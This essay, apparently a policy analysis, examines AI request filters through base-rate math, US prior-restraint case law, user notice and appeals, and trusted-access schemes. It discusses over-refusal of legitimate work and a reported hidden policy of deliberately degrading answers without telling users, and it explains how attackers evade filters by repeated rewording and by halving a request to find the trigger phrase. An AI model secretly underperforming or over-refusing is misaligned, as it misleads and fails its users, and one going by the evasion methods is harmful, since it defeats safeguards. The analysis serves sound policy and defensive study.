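Almost every request the filter blocks is legitimate, even though the filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks only 0.38% of legitimate ones. Before the filter runs, the odds that a request is harmful are 1 to 100,000. A harmful request is 250 times as likely as a legitimate one to be flagged (95% divided by 0.38%), so the odds that a flagged request is harmful are 1 to 400. With the same catch rate and an error rate of 0.05%, a flag would multiply the odds by 1,900, bringing them to about 1 to 53.

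Catching the last five harmful requests would improve the ratio only from 400 to 380. The ratio depends far more on how many requests are harmful, and nobody knows that number because developers can count only the harmful requests that someone has found.

Whether 400 wrongful blocks for each harm prevented is acceptable depends on how bad each error is. If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the filter is worth having at that ratio. If a missed harm is only 100 times as bad, the filter does more harm than good at 400 to 1 but not at 53 to 1.

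A filter can pass this test on average even if its threshold is too low. Suppose the higher-scoring blocked requests include 5,000 legitimate ones and 90 harmful ones, or about 56 to one, while the lower-scoring ones include 33,000 legitimate ones and five harmful ones, or 6,600 to one. If one missed harm is as bad as 1,000 wrongful blocks, the developer should raise the threshold to let the lower-scoring group through, even though the filter as a whole passes with a ratio of 400 to one. The developer should therefore apply the formula to requests that score near the threshold.

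### When the possible harm is enormous

The formula breaks down if C_m is large enough. If a developer decides that helping to cause an epidemic is a billion times as bad as wrongly blocking a question, the cut-off is one in a billion. In the example above, five of the roughly 9.96 million requests that the filter lets through are harmful, or about one in 2 million. That is far above the cut-off, so under the formula the developer should block all of those requests too, even the ones for recipes, no matter how many wrongful blocks result.

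Judge Warren's "disparity of risk" in the *Progressive* case had the same flaw, and the remedy is again to count only the harm that the answer adds. If an epidemic is a billion times as bad as a wrongful block, and answering a harmful request raises the chance of an epidemic by one in a million, C_m is 1,000. The one-in-a-million estimate may be badly wrong, but the developer can defend it, revise it and compare it with other people's estimates. It can't do that if it treats the harm as infinite.

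A defender of wide margins can reply with the precautionary principle from environmental policy, which holds that when a harm might be severe and irreversible, regulators should act before scientists have proved the danger. American free speech law mostly requires the government to show the danger before it restricts the speech. Schauer's *Is it Better to Be Safe than Sorry?* describes most free speech disputes as arguments about causes, such as whether publishing instructions for a bomb makes bombings more likely. Anthropic cannot wait for an answer to the equivalent question about pathogens, since the evidence that its filter was too loose might be an outbreak.

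The reply is strong on timing. A developer that starts with a wide safety margin can narrow it as it learns more, and the people it blocked can ask again. But it cannot take back an answer that explained how to spread a disease. So where one answer might be catastrophic, it makes sense to start too strict and relax later, as Anthropic did with biology.

Precaution is a poor reason for keeping a filter broad indefinitely. Blocking biology questions also carries some risk of a catastrophe, because it stops people who develop vaccines and track outbreaks. And if uncertainty alone justifies a block, no finding will ever be enough to lift it. A developer that relies on the precautionary principle should say at the start which test results would lead it to narrow the filter, and set a deadline for running the tests.

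### Attackers who try again

The 100 harmful requests might come from five people instead of the 100 separate people assumed in the example. Each of the five might submit twenty versions of the same request, with only the last getting through. The filter would still catch 95 of the 100 requests, and the developer could truthfully report a catch rate of 95%, even though all five people got their answers.

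If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker has a 51% chance of at least one success after 14 attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁴) and about a 95% chance after 60. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that catches one wording will usually catch similar ones. But an attacker who studies which requests are blocked may improve with each attempt.

The developer should therefore measure how long a determined person takes to succeed, as Cunningham and colleagues did with their paid testers, and look at accounts as well as requests. Each request has a 0.38% chance of being blocked if it comes from a typical honest user and a 95% chance if it comes from an attacker. If one user in 100,000 is an attacker, two blocks in two requests raise the probability that the account belongs to an attacker from 0.001% to about 38%.

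That calculation is wrong for a virologist. In the small test of Fable 5, the filter blocked 73% of the virology questions. Among people who ask such questions all day, a block is only about 1.3 times as likely for an attacker (95% divided by 73%), so it is almost no evidence of bad intent. A developer that bans accounts after a fixed number of blocks will ban its virologists. It should instead compare each account with others in the same field.

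### Costs that the developer does not see

The company's logs record only part of the harm from wrongful blocks. Youn, drawing on Schauer, explains that a censor who bans a film has not chilled the filmmaker, because the ban itself stopped the screening. Chilling is the indirect effect, such as the next film never being made. Similarly, if a filter sends a nurse's question to a weaker model, the nurse may not ask the next one, and that unasked question will not appear in the logs.

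If a wrongful block also leads the user to give up two later questions that the filter would have allowed, each wrongful block loses three questions. If a missed harm is as bad as losing 1,000 questions, the cut-off should then be 0.3% rather than 0.1%. The figure of two is hypothetical, and some judges distrust claims that a rule deters lawful speech. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), Justice Byron White found it "quite incredible" that libel suits by private citizens were stopping the press from printing the truth. A developer can test such claims better than a court can, by checking how often blocked users return to a topic.

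Users cannot complain about a block they do not know about, so Fable 5's hidden limits on building language models would have made wrongful blocks seem harmless. After Anthropic decided to make the limits visible, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff," and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

### Costs that fall on different people

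The formula adds up the harm from errors but does not account for who bears it. A filter that wrongly blocks 38,000 requests a day might stop one question each from 38,000 people, who would hardly notice, or 38 questions each from 1,000 virologists, who could not use the model for their work. The formula gives the same total in both cases. Tushnet makes the general point in *The First Amendment and Political Risk* (2012), which treats free speech doctrine as a response to the risk of harm from speech and lists who bears that risk as one way cases differ.

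Kagan's opinion in *Counterman* weighed the risk that fear of prosecution would silence speakers. Norton (2025) adds that fear can also silence the people those speakers target. Whalen cancelled concerts, which were also speech, and the rule that protects fearful speakers did not restore them.

The victims of a missed harm usually have no connection with the AI company. Patients at a hospital that loses its computers to an attack never agreed to the risk and gained nothing from the model, while the user whose debugging request the filter blocked chose the service and benefits from it on other days. This is a good reason to give missed harms more weight than users would, but it doesn't justify putting nearly all the wrongful blocks on a few professions. A developer should limit wrongful blocks in each field as well as in total traffic.

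The company bears little of the harm from either wrongful blocks or misses. It loses some subscriptions when it blocks too much and some reputation when it misses something. After the government's ban in June 2026, a miss that alarmed officials was very expensive for the company whether or not it could hurt anybody. If the company sets the threshold according to its own losses, the threshold will depend on what officials notice. Publishing how heavily it weighs misses against wrongful blocks would let outsiders see whether this had happened.

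### Moving the threshold or improving the classifier

In *Speiser*, Brennan wrote that separating legitimate from illegitimate speech called for "more sensitive tools" than California had used. A better classifier is such a tool, because it can reduce wrongful blocks and missed harms at once.

The table below uses the same 10 million requests. The higher threshold lets through the lower-scoring group described above, and the better classifier reduces the wrongful block rate to 0.05% without missing more harmful requests. Each total counts one unit for every wrongful block and adds the units assigned to the missed harms.

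| | Wrongful blocks | Missed harms | Total if a miss costs 100 | Total if a miss costs 1,000 | Total if a miss costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current filter | 38,000 | 5 | 38,500 | 43,000 | 88,000 |
| Same filter, higher threshold | 5,000 | 10 | 6,000 | 15,000 | 105,000 |
| Better classifier | 5,000 | 5 | 5,500 | 10,000 | 55,000 |

Raising the threshold is a large improvement if a missed harm is 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, but a mistake if it is 10,000 times as bad. The better classifier gives the best result in every column. People who disagree about the value of a blocked question and the danger of a missed one can therefore still agree to improve the classifier, which matters when nobody can establish the ratio.

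In Hasan and Biswas' tests of trained refusals, Qwen-2.5-7B refused fewer harmless prompts than Llama-3-8B and also gave fewer unsafe answers, so Llama's developer had room to reduce both errors without deciding which matters more. Choosing between Qwen and Falcon-3-7B does involve a trade-off. Falcon gave no unsafe answers to harmful prompts, against 0.16% for Qwen, but refused 9.47% of harmless ones, against 0.80%. At these rates, if 1,000 of 10,000 prompts were harmful, choosing Falcon would mean about 780 more wrongful refusals and 1.6 fewer unsafe answers, or roughly 490 refusals for each unsafe answer prevented. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm an unsafe answer does compared with a wrongful refusal.

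A developer should also look for a more precise rule before it accepts a ratio that passes the formula. In the earlier example of 1,000 biology requests, if a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the formula supports going back to a ban on all biology, which stops 849 more legitimate requests to catch one dangerous one. The added category for dangerous bacteria would catch the same request while stopping only 19 more legitimate ones. American courts often ask whether the government could have reached its goal while restricting less speech, and a developer can ask the same question about its filter before it widens a margin.

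A developer can change a threshold within minutes, but improving a classifier takes weeks. Lowering the threshold is therefore a sensible response to a newly discovered bypass in a dangerous field, provided the developer raises it again once a better classifier is ready.

No classifier can avoid every error, because an authorised penetration tester and a burglar can send the same message. Even a perfect classifier could determine from that message only how often people who send it mean harm. If one in 50 does, the developer can block 49 testers to stop one burglar, answer all 50, or find out something about the person asking.

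## What the user is told and how a block is reviewed

A filter will block legitimate requests every day, whatever threshold its developer picks. The harm from each mistake depends partly on whether the user learns of it and can get it corrected. American courts worked out minimum procedures for censors in the 1960s, mostly in film cases.

### Freedman v. Maryland

In 1962 Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore theatre owner, decided to test Maryland's film censorship law. Only four states and a few cities still censored films, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia. Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak*, a French film about the Irish revolution, without submitting it to the state's Board of Censors. The state admitted that the board would have licensed the film, but it prosecuted him for not submitting it, and he was found guilty.

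The law gave the board no deadline. If the board rejected a film, the exhibitor could not show it unless he sued and won. In the only reported case that recorded the timing, the first court ruling took four months and the final victory took six. Maryland's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case, so the board's mistaken rejections stood only when nobody sued.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), no justice voted to uphold the conviction. Justice William Brennan wrote that a state may make exhibitors submit films in advance only under three conditions:

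1. The censor has to prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
2. Within a short fixed period, the censor has to license the film or go to court, and any ban before the ruling must be as short as possible.
3. The court has to decide promptly.

Brennan thought that slow review would make the censor's decision final in practice, because an exhibitor rarely has enough at stake in one film to justify a long lawsuit, and the distributor can show it in another state. His model was a New York procedure for obscene books, which gave the seller a hearing one day after both sides had set out their case and a decision within two days of the hearing. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a procedure that took 50 to 57 days before the censor went to court.

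### Applying the three conditions to a filter

A blocked user is in much the same position as the exhibitor, since getting one answer is rarely worth contesting a block and another company's model may be good enough. The conditions are therefore worth adapting, although none fits perfectly.

A wide safety margin puts the burden of proof on the user at the moment of the block, but the developer can take that burden back during review. If a user disputes a block, the reviewer should have to name the category in the written rule that covers the request, and lift the block if none does. The user should not have to prove good intentions. This procedure would not have helped people who asked Fable 5 about proteins in June 2026, because the rule then covered almost all biology. The developer therefore needs evidence to justify each category as well as each block.

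A restraint is easy to keep short when a better classifier can recheck a flagged request within seconds. Brennan's deadline is harder to copy, because it forced the censor to act in time or lift the restraint. A developer could adopt this rule for less dangerous categories and answer the user if no reviewer upholds a disputed block within a day. This would not work for pathogens, because attackers would flood the reviewers with disputes until the deadlines passed.

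Input filters fail the condition of a prompt court decision outright, because no judge hears disputes over blocked chats. There are also far too many blocks for anyone to review them all. In the earlier example, a service receives 10 million requests a day, and its filter blocks about 38,000 legitimate requests and 95 harmful ones. At ten minutes each, reviewing every block would take nearly 800 full-time staff.

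If users disputed only 1% of the blocks on legitimate requests, eight staff could handle the 380 disputes a day. But attackers have more reason than students to dispute a block. If they disputed all 95 blocks on harmful requests, they would account for one dispute in five. If reviewers wrongly granted 5% of the attackers' disputes, about five more harmful answers would get out each day, roughly doubling the number that already get past the filter.

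In the most dangerous fields, using disputes to correct the rule and the classifier is therefore safer than releasing individual answers. If a reviewer finds that the filter blocked a harmless school question, the correction can help everyone who asks something similar. But it may take weeks, which is too late to help the person who complained.

Company reviewers also lack a judge's independence. Brennan wanted courts involved because a censor's job is to censor. The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to run a complaint process that is not wholly automated. It also lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body, whose decisions do not bind the platform. The complaint rules apply to services that publish users' posts, so they probably don't cover a private chat with a model, but a developer could adopt a similar arrangement voluntarily.

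### Switching off a library's filter

Courts have been more willing to accept filters that people can easily get past. The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 denied federal internet funding to public libraries unless they installed software to block obscene images and, for children, other harmful ones. The software of the time judged pages by their words, so it missed some pornography and blocked thousands of harmless pages. The Act let librarians switch the filter off for adults who were doing "bona fide research" or had another lawful purpose.

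In *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Children's Internet Protection Act by six votes to three, without a majority opinion. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four justices, thought libraries could choose websites much as they choose books. He wrote that if wrongful blocks were a constitutional problem, it was solved because patrons could easily have the filter switched off. The government's lawyer had told the Court that patrons would not have to explain why they wanted this.

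Justice Anthony Kennedy thought there was little to the case if a librarian would unblock a page "without significant delay", but he left room for a new challenge wherever librarians failed to do so. Justice Stephen Breyer thought asking a librarian was no more burdensome than requesting a book from closed stacks or waiting for an interlibrary loan.

Justice David Souter, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissented because he did not believe the government's assurance. The Act said only that libraries "may" unblock, and the lower court had found that unblocking could take days. He said he would not have dissented if adults could get an unfiltered computer simply by asking. Eight of the nine justices therefore treated easy unblocking as a good remedy for wrongful blocks.

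Only Justice John Paul Stevens thought that letting patrons ask for the filter to be removed could not save the Act, because they would rarely know what it was hiding and so would not know whether to ask. He compared this to keeping part of a library's collection in unmarked, locked rooms.

The library filter mainly protected children, so a librarian could switch it off for an adult without defeating its purpose. Fable 5's filters are meant to stop adults from harming other people, and an attacker could ask to have them switched off as easily as a nurse could. Unblocking on request therefore suits only filters that protect the user, such as one that hides violent stories. For biology and cybersecurity, the developer has to offer another quick route, such as an answer from a weaker model or access for vetted users. The developer can still apply Kennedy's phrase by measuring how long someone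 with a legitimate request has to wait for a useful answer.

### What can follow a flag

Breyer also asked whether the government could reach its goal in a less restrictive way, and whether the harm to speech was out of proportion to that goal. A developer can ask the same questions about each way its system might handle a flagged request.

The mildest response is a clarifying question. If someone asks how to scan a network for open ports, the system can ask whose network it is, which an honest user can answer in a few seconds. An attacker can lie, so the question helps only if the reply changes what the model writes. For example, someone who claims to be checking their own program can paste in the code, and the model can explain the flaw in it instead of describing a general method of attack.

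A limited answer, like the ones OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give, leaves out the dangerous details and keeps the explanation. It restricts the user less than a refusal does, provided the model mentions that it has left something out.

Fallback with notice gives the user a full answer from a weaker model and tells them about the switch. It is often the least restrictive response that still withholds the stronger model's uplift, but it also makes a wider filter easier to justify. It fails when the task needs the stronger model or when the weaker model's own filters also block the request.

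A user who is refused and told why has no answer, but can reword the request, open a textbook or try another company's model. Refusing with a reason is the right response when no weaker model should answer either. For example, Anthropic recommends no fallback for requests that try to make a model write out its internal reasoning, and advises developers to change the prompt.

Silent degradation means deliberately giving a worse answer without telling the user. It is harsher than a refusal, even though the user gets an answer. A programmer who trusts that answer may spend days looking for a mistake in their own work, and has no reason to complain or switch to another model.

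Banning the account is the harshest response, because it stops every later request, including the harmless ones. It also has Anthropic's most formal appeal process. According to the company's help pages, a banned user can log in to the closed account and fill out a form, and Anthropic's safety staff can review the case. Anthropic (2025) reported that it banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, received 35,000 appeals and overturned 1,000 bans, or about 3% of the appeals. For the second half, it reported 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, again about 3%. The low rate could mean that most of the bans were right or that reviewers seldom changed their minds. Maryland's censors lost every reported appeal, but there were only three, all brought by people who thought a lawsuit was worth the effort.

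### What Fable 5 tells its users

When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the same block, because the original request is still in the conversation, so the company suggests editing the message. Users can also turn off automatic switching and decide what to do after each block.

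The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its stored memory of the user, so text the user never wrote can cause a block. A lawyer who uploads 300 pages of evidence might lose access to Fable 5 because of one paragraph about a toxin. The help page doesn't mention a way to find out which item caused the block. Naming the file would save the lawyer a lot of time and reveal little to an attacker, who already knows what they uploaded.

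Developers who build on Fable 5 get more detail. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories of refusal: cybersecurity, biology, AI development, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms. Most refusals come with a category and a short explanation, such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." That explanation identifies the subject but hardly gives a reason. Armijo wanted reasons that a lay user could understand. Anthropic has already published examples of what its cybersecurity filter blocks, so it could tell a user that a request looked like writing an exploit without revealing anything new.

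This information may never reach the person who asked the question. For developers, automatic fallback to a weaker model is off by default, and a refused request returns a normal response with no text instead of an error message. A developer who hasn't planned for this may show customers a blank screen. When a developer turns on fallback, Anthropic's servers can send later messages in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Those responses name the model but don't indicate that an earlier message was blocked.

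A user who disagrees with a block can send feedback, which Anthropic uses to make the filters narrower. The help page does not offer a decision on the individual case or a deadline.

Some users now pay for requests that the filter blocks. Under the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal cost nothing if it came before the model had written anything. By September the company was charging for such refusals in biology, AI development and reasoning extraction, but not in cybersecurity. It says charging disrupts large-scale attempts to get around the filters, and that it sees few false positives in the categories it charges for.

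At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 400 tokens costs 0.4 cents, and one with 400,000 tokens of research papers costs $4. An attacker who tries 100,000 short variations pays about $400, which might discourage an amateur but not a government.

Blocking a legitimate virology question is not a false positive if the rule covers virology, so the company's point about false positives is less reassuring than it sounds. A virologist can therefore pay $4 for a blocked request, then pay again for the weaker model's answer, with only a partial credit.

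Freedman also argued that Maryland's licence fee was a tax on speech, a question the Court left undecided. A private company may set its own prices, but charging for blocked requests makes legitimate users pay when the filter blocks them as a precaution. Anthropic could refund the charge whenever a reviewer finds the request harmless, while still charging attackers.

### Safeguards that users could not see

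Anthropic originally limited Fable 5's help with AI development without notifying users. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the policy from the model's 319-page system card. When a request seemed aimed at building frontier language models, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations or applying a small amount of extra training. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

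Those small percentages imply a heavy burden on a few customers. If the affected organisations sent as much traffic as the average customer, at least 30% of their requests would have received a deliberately worse answer. AI developers probably send far more than average, which would lower the share. Critics told Fortune that a tool should either do what a user asks or make clear that it won't.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the explanation Anthropic gave when it made the limits visible. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. It could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic apologised for choosing the hidden safeguard and wrote that users "should have visibility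 into the safeguards we have in place, and why".

The original reasoning has some merit, because an attacker who can see a block can keep rewording the request until it gets through. A visible filter therefore needs a wide safety margin, which stops more legitimate requests. But nobody outside the company could have checked the claim of very few false positives, because the people affected could not tell. Anyone testing Fable 5 on AI development work would also have measured a weakened model without realising it.

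Anthropic's launch-day developer guide had no refusal category for AI development, but its current documentation does. The restriction remains, although Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it. Anthropic defends it partly on national security grounds, saying it doesn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to catch up in chips and software (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The developer documentation mentions only the commercial terms that forbid customers from building competing models. Someone might accept a block for national security but object to one that protects Anthropic from competition, so the notice should give both grounds if both apply.

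### How much to explain

Every explanation also helps attackers. Suppose that one of 64 phrases in a long request triggers a block. An attacker who can see only whether a request gets through can find the phrase in six tries by removing half the phrases at a time, because 2⁶ = 64. If the notice quoted the phrase, the attacker would need only one try. Quoting it therefore saves a determined attacker five tries, but it also helps an honest user, who might never have made the six tries needed to find the phrase.

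This suggests that, once users can see that a request was blocked, giving detailed reasons is safer than developers tend to assume. But real classifiers react to combinations of words, so attackers have to search longer for what triggered the block, and quoting the phrase helps them more. Showing the classifier's score would be worse, because attackers could see whether each new wording was getting closer to the threshold even while the filter kept blocking it.

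A reasonable compromise is to tell users that a request was blocked, which file caused the block, which published category applied and which model answered. The developer can keep the scores, threshold and triggering words private, but it then has to show in some other way that the private part of the process is fair.

EFF, a digital rights group, argued in 2020 that automated moderation of social media posts should be transparent, easy to appeal and temporary. In 2026 it concluded that automated moderation had become permanent while many of the safeguards were still missing. AI developers could avoid the same outcome by publishing how many requests they blocked in each category, how many of those blocks users disputed and how many of the disputed blocks reviewers reversed. Anthropic already publishes similar numbers for account bans.

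Outside auditors can examine what a developer cannot publish, such as its thresholds and test requests. Before launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty in which outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for ways past Fable 5's classifiers. It could also pay people to find legitimate requests that the classifiers block, since an auditor who looks only for missed harms will tend to recommend a stricter filter.

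A developer should also have people review a random sample of blocked requests, whether or not anyone complained. At ten minutes each, eight reviewers could read about 400 a day. Reviewing a sample is the closest a filter can come to *Freedman*, which required the censor, not the exhibitor, to start the review. It would also catch mistaken blocks of people who gave up after one attempt.

The reviewers would have to read private conversations. Anthropic already keeps traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to find false positives, and logs each time an employee views it. Users can agree to a review when they dispute a block, so a developer could read those conversations in full and remove names and other identifying details from the random sample.

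## Giving verified users wider access

A hospital laboratory that grows a dangerous bacterium to check its diagnostic tests may ask the same question as someone planning an attack. Neither a classifier nor a human reviewer can tell the two apart from the text alone.

Under a trusted access scheme, the developer verifies users' identities and gives those it approves a version of the model with fewer filters. Anthropic meant to block high-risk dual-use cyber work on Fable 5 only until it had such controls.

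The gain from verifying users can be large. Suppose 5,000 people ask for help that a penetration tester would need, and that 100 are attackers and the rest are testers. If the developer vets everyone and approves 80% of the testers and 2% of the attackers, 3,920 testers and 2 attackers get access.

| Group | Testers | Attackers | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4,900 | 100 | 2% |
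| Approved | 3,920 | 2 | 0.05% |
| Not approved | 980 | 98 | 9.1% |

If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the cut-off for blocking is about a 0.1% chance of harm, and a developer that does no vetting should block all 5,000 people. With vetting, it can help 3,920 testers, while the two attackers it lets through do as much harm as 2,000 wrongful blocks. If the vetting let in four attackers, the scheme would do slightly more harm than good.

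Vetting also raises the share of attackers among unapproved users from one in 50 to one in 11, which gives the developer a stronger reason to block the 980 honest testers who remain.

### What courts require of a licence

Trusted access is a form of licensing, which the law of prior restraint developed to oppose. But American courts uphold some permit schemes, and three decisions show what the courts look for.

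In 1963, Fred Shuttlesworth marched in defiance of a Birmingham law that let the city commission refuse a parade permit whenever it thought "public welfare, peace, safety, health, decency, good order, morals or convenience" required it. Four years later, Alabama's highest court tried to save the law by reading it as a traffic rule. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), Justice Potter Stewart wrote that a licensing law needs "narrow, objective, and definite standards". He added that nobody could have guessed the Alabama court's reading in 1963, and applicants have to know the criteria when they apply.

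*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988) concerned a suburb of Cleveland whose mayor decided each year which newspapers could put newsracks on public property. The mayor had to give reasons for refusing, but the law did not limit which reasons were acceptable. The *Plain Dealer* sued without applying for a permit and won by four votes to three. Justice William Brennan thought that a newspaper that needs the mayor's approval every year may soften its criticism of the mayor, even if the mayor never refuses anyone. Without written standards, outsiders also can't tell an honest refusal from a vindictive one, because an official can always find a respectable reason afterward.

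The Supreme Court required fewer safeguards in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) than in *Freedman*. Chicago required a permit for any park event with more than 50 people. Campaigners for legal marijuana, who had received some permits and been refused others, argued that the city should have to go to court whenever it refused one, as film censors must under *Freedman*. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, said that the *Freedman* rules were for officials who judge content, while Chicago's permit rules applied equally to picnics and rallies. The city still needed adequate standards, and courts had to be able to review its refusals. Chicago's rules met that test because they listed 13 grounds for refusal, set a 28-day limit for decisions, required written reasons, and allowed an internal appeal.

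An AI developer's scheme restricts access based on what people ask about, so it is closer to film censorship than to Chicago's picnic permits. The lenient standard in *Thomas* is still a useful minimum. These cases are normally only an analogy for a private company, but they may apply directly to the schemes in which the US government takes part.

### The schemes in late 2026

Anthropic started two schemes in April 2026. Project Glasswing gave organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview, and the original Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams looser filters on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October the company merged them. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the new version has three tiers, all of which include its most capable models. The table takes its criteria from Claims Journal's *Anthropic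 Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, and its review times from Blanco's *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (2026).

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, critical infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reported vulnerabilities | Incident response, malware analysis | Anthropic aims to answer within a few days |
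| Red Team | Organisations only | Also authorised penetration testing and red-teaming (simulated attacks) | A few weeks |
| Specialized | A small group authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | The fewest restrictions | Anthropic and the US government vet each member together |

Approved users still face some filters. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes security specialists accepting closer monitoring in exchange for models without filters. But as Blanco notes, the Red Team tier still blocks help with physical damage or mass disruption, such as deploying ransomware.

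The Defense tier covers incident response and malware analysis, which Anthropic's July rule for Fable 5 listed as benign work that the filter was not meant to block. By October, Anthropic was saying that the safeguards on its public models, including Fable 5.1, blocked most cyber work. Anthropic's safety margin apparently covers much of what the July rule allowed, so a security team may need a licence to use the models for that work.

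The Life Sciences Verification Program loosens only the biology filters. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September 2026. The company's September announcement described the eligible group only as life sciences professionals. Scientists can now also apply to use the newest model's stronger biology abilities, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

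When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, individuals could verify their identity online, companies could request access for a whole team through their OpenAI representative, and researchers who needed more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only programme. In April OpenAI added higher tiers and a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests. It said it wanted to use clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, to avoid deciding arbitrarily who got access. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu reports enrolling in OpenAI's scheme and then applying to Anthropic's, and calls the two similar.

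### How the schemes compare with a lawful permit

Anthropic's cyber tiers are much more definite than Birmingham's parade law, since they specify the kinds of work and applicant that qualify. The evidence applicants need is less clear, and three days after the launch Blanco was still expecting a webinar on 14 October to explain it. A criterion like "a record of reported vulnerabilities" is objective only if the company says how many are needed and how serious they must be. "Life sciences professionals" is vaguer, because it could include or exclude a doctoral student or a retired virologist.

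An identity check like OpenAI's basic one comes closest to meeting the standard in *Shuttlesworth*, because a passport is either valid or not. But it reveals little about intent. It mainly makes bans and police reports more effective, which may be enough for routine security work but not for pathogens. A biology scheme therefore has to judge people's work and institutions, which will require more discretion.

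The review times are reasonable for planned work, and the few weeks for the Red Team tier are similar to Chicago's 28-day limit. But some work can't wait that long. Shuttlesworth's march took place on Good Friday, and Justice John Harlan, concurring, objected that Birmingham offered no ruling quick enough for an event planned around Easter. A hospital that finds ransomware on a Saturday night needs help that night, so a review that takes a few days helps only if the hospital applied beforehand. A developer could grant provisional access for a few days to organisations whose identity it can confirm quickly, then finish the review.

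Reuters' account of the October tiers mentions no appeal for rejected applicants, and Anthropic's appeal form covers account bans rather than rejected applications. Giving written reasons and letting a second person review a rejection would take little work, because there are far fewer applications than blocked requests.

The danger in *Lakewood* applies most directly to security researchers, some of whom build their reputations by finding ways around AI models' safeguards. A researcher who depends on Anthropic for access to Mythos has a reason to soften public criticism of the company. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has rejected anybody for criticising it, but Brennan's argument did not depend on the mayor having abused his power. The marijuana campaigners in *Thomas* feared that Chicago would relax its rules for groups it favoured, and Scalia answered that courts could intervene if a pattern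 of favouritism appeared. Outsiders can see such a pattern only if the developer publishes how many people applied, how many it approved and how long they waited, broken down by country and type of applicant.

The Specialized tier raises a harder legal question because officials help choose its members. If an official vetoed a company for reasons that no published rule mentions, the company could cite *Shuttlesworth*. But a court would first have to decide whether access to a powerful hacking tool involves speech, and judges who share Thomas Nelson's view in *Bernstein* would probably say it doesn't.

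### People the schemes leave out

According to Anthropic's help pages, individuals such as independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters (people whom companies pay for finding flaws) can apply only for Defense access. Yet a bounty hunter who attacks a company's website with its permission is doing much the same work as penetration testing, which belongs to the Red Team tier and is open only to organisations. Customers on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans can get Defense access, while the higher tiers require an enterprise or developer account. Anthropic adds that people who use Claude through another company's product can apply only if that product supports the programme, and cannot get Specialized access.

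Students and newcomers need a record of reported vulnerabilities to qualify for access to the model, but that access would help them build the record. Under its separate plan for academic laboratories, Anthropic says it verifies a principal investigator, who can then add the lab's other researchers. The Cyber Verification Program could similarly let professors vouch for students, and professors would risk their reputations if they vouched carelessly. People without a professor or an employer would still need another route, perhaps a supervised exam.

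For people outside the United States, access has depended heavily on the US government. In June 2026 Anthropic expanded Glasswing, which had about 50 organisations, to 150 more from over fifteen countries. Techzine, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had joined. Days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, and said it was coordinating with the government to admit more partners in the US and abroad.

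Britain's AI Security Institute had come closer than any other outside tester to a general method of bypassing Fable 5's filters. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic excluded the institute from a model's pre-release testing for the first time. These models find flaws in software that hospitals and power companies use worldwide, so excluding foreign defenders leaves many potential victims without the best tool.

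Access has helped find many software flaws, but repairs have lagged. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these were serious. Blanco cites a calculation by *The Register*, a technology news site, that Anthropic's figures listed only 516 of 5,674 confirmed flaws as fixed. Anthropic says this undercounts repairs, since fewer than half its partners reported them. Still, the gap suggests giving priority to the people who maintain the software, many of whom are volunteers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for this kind of work.

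### Identity checks and stored conversations

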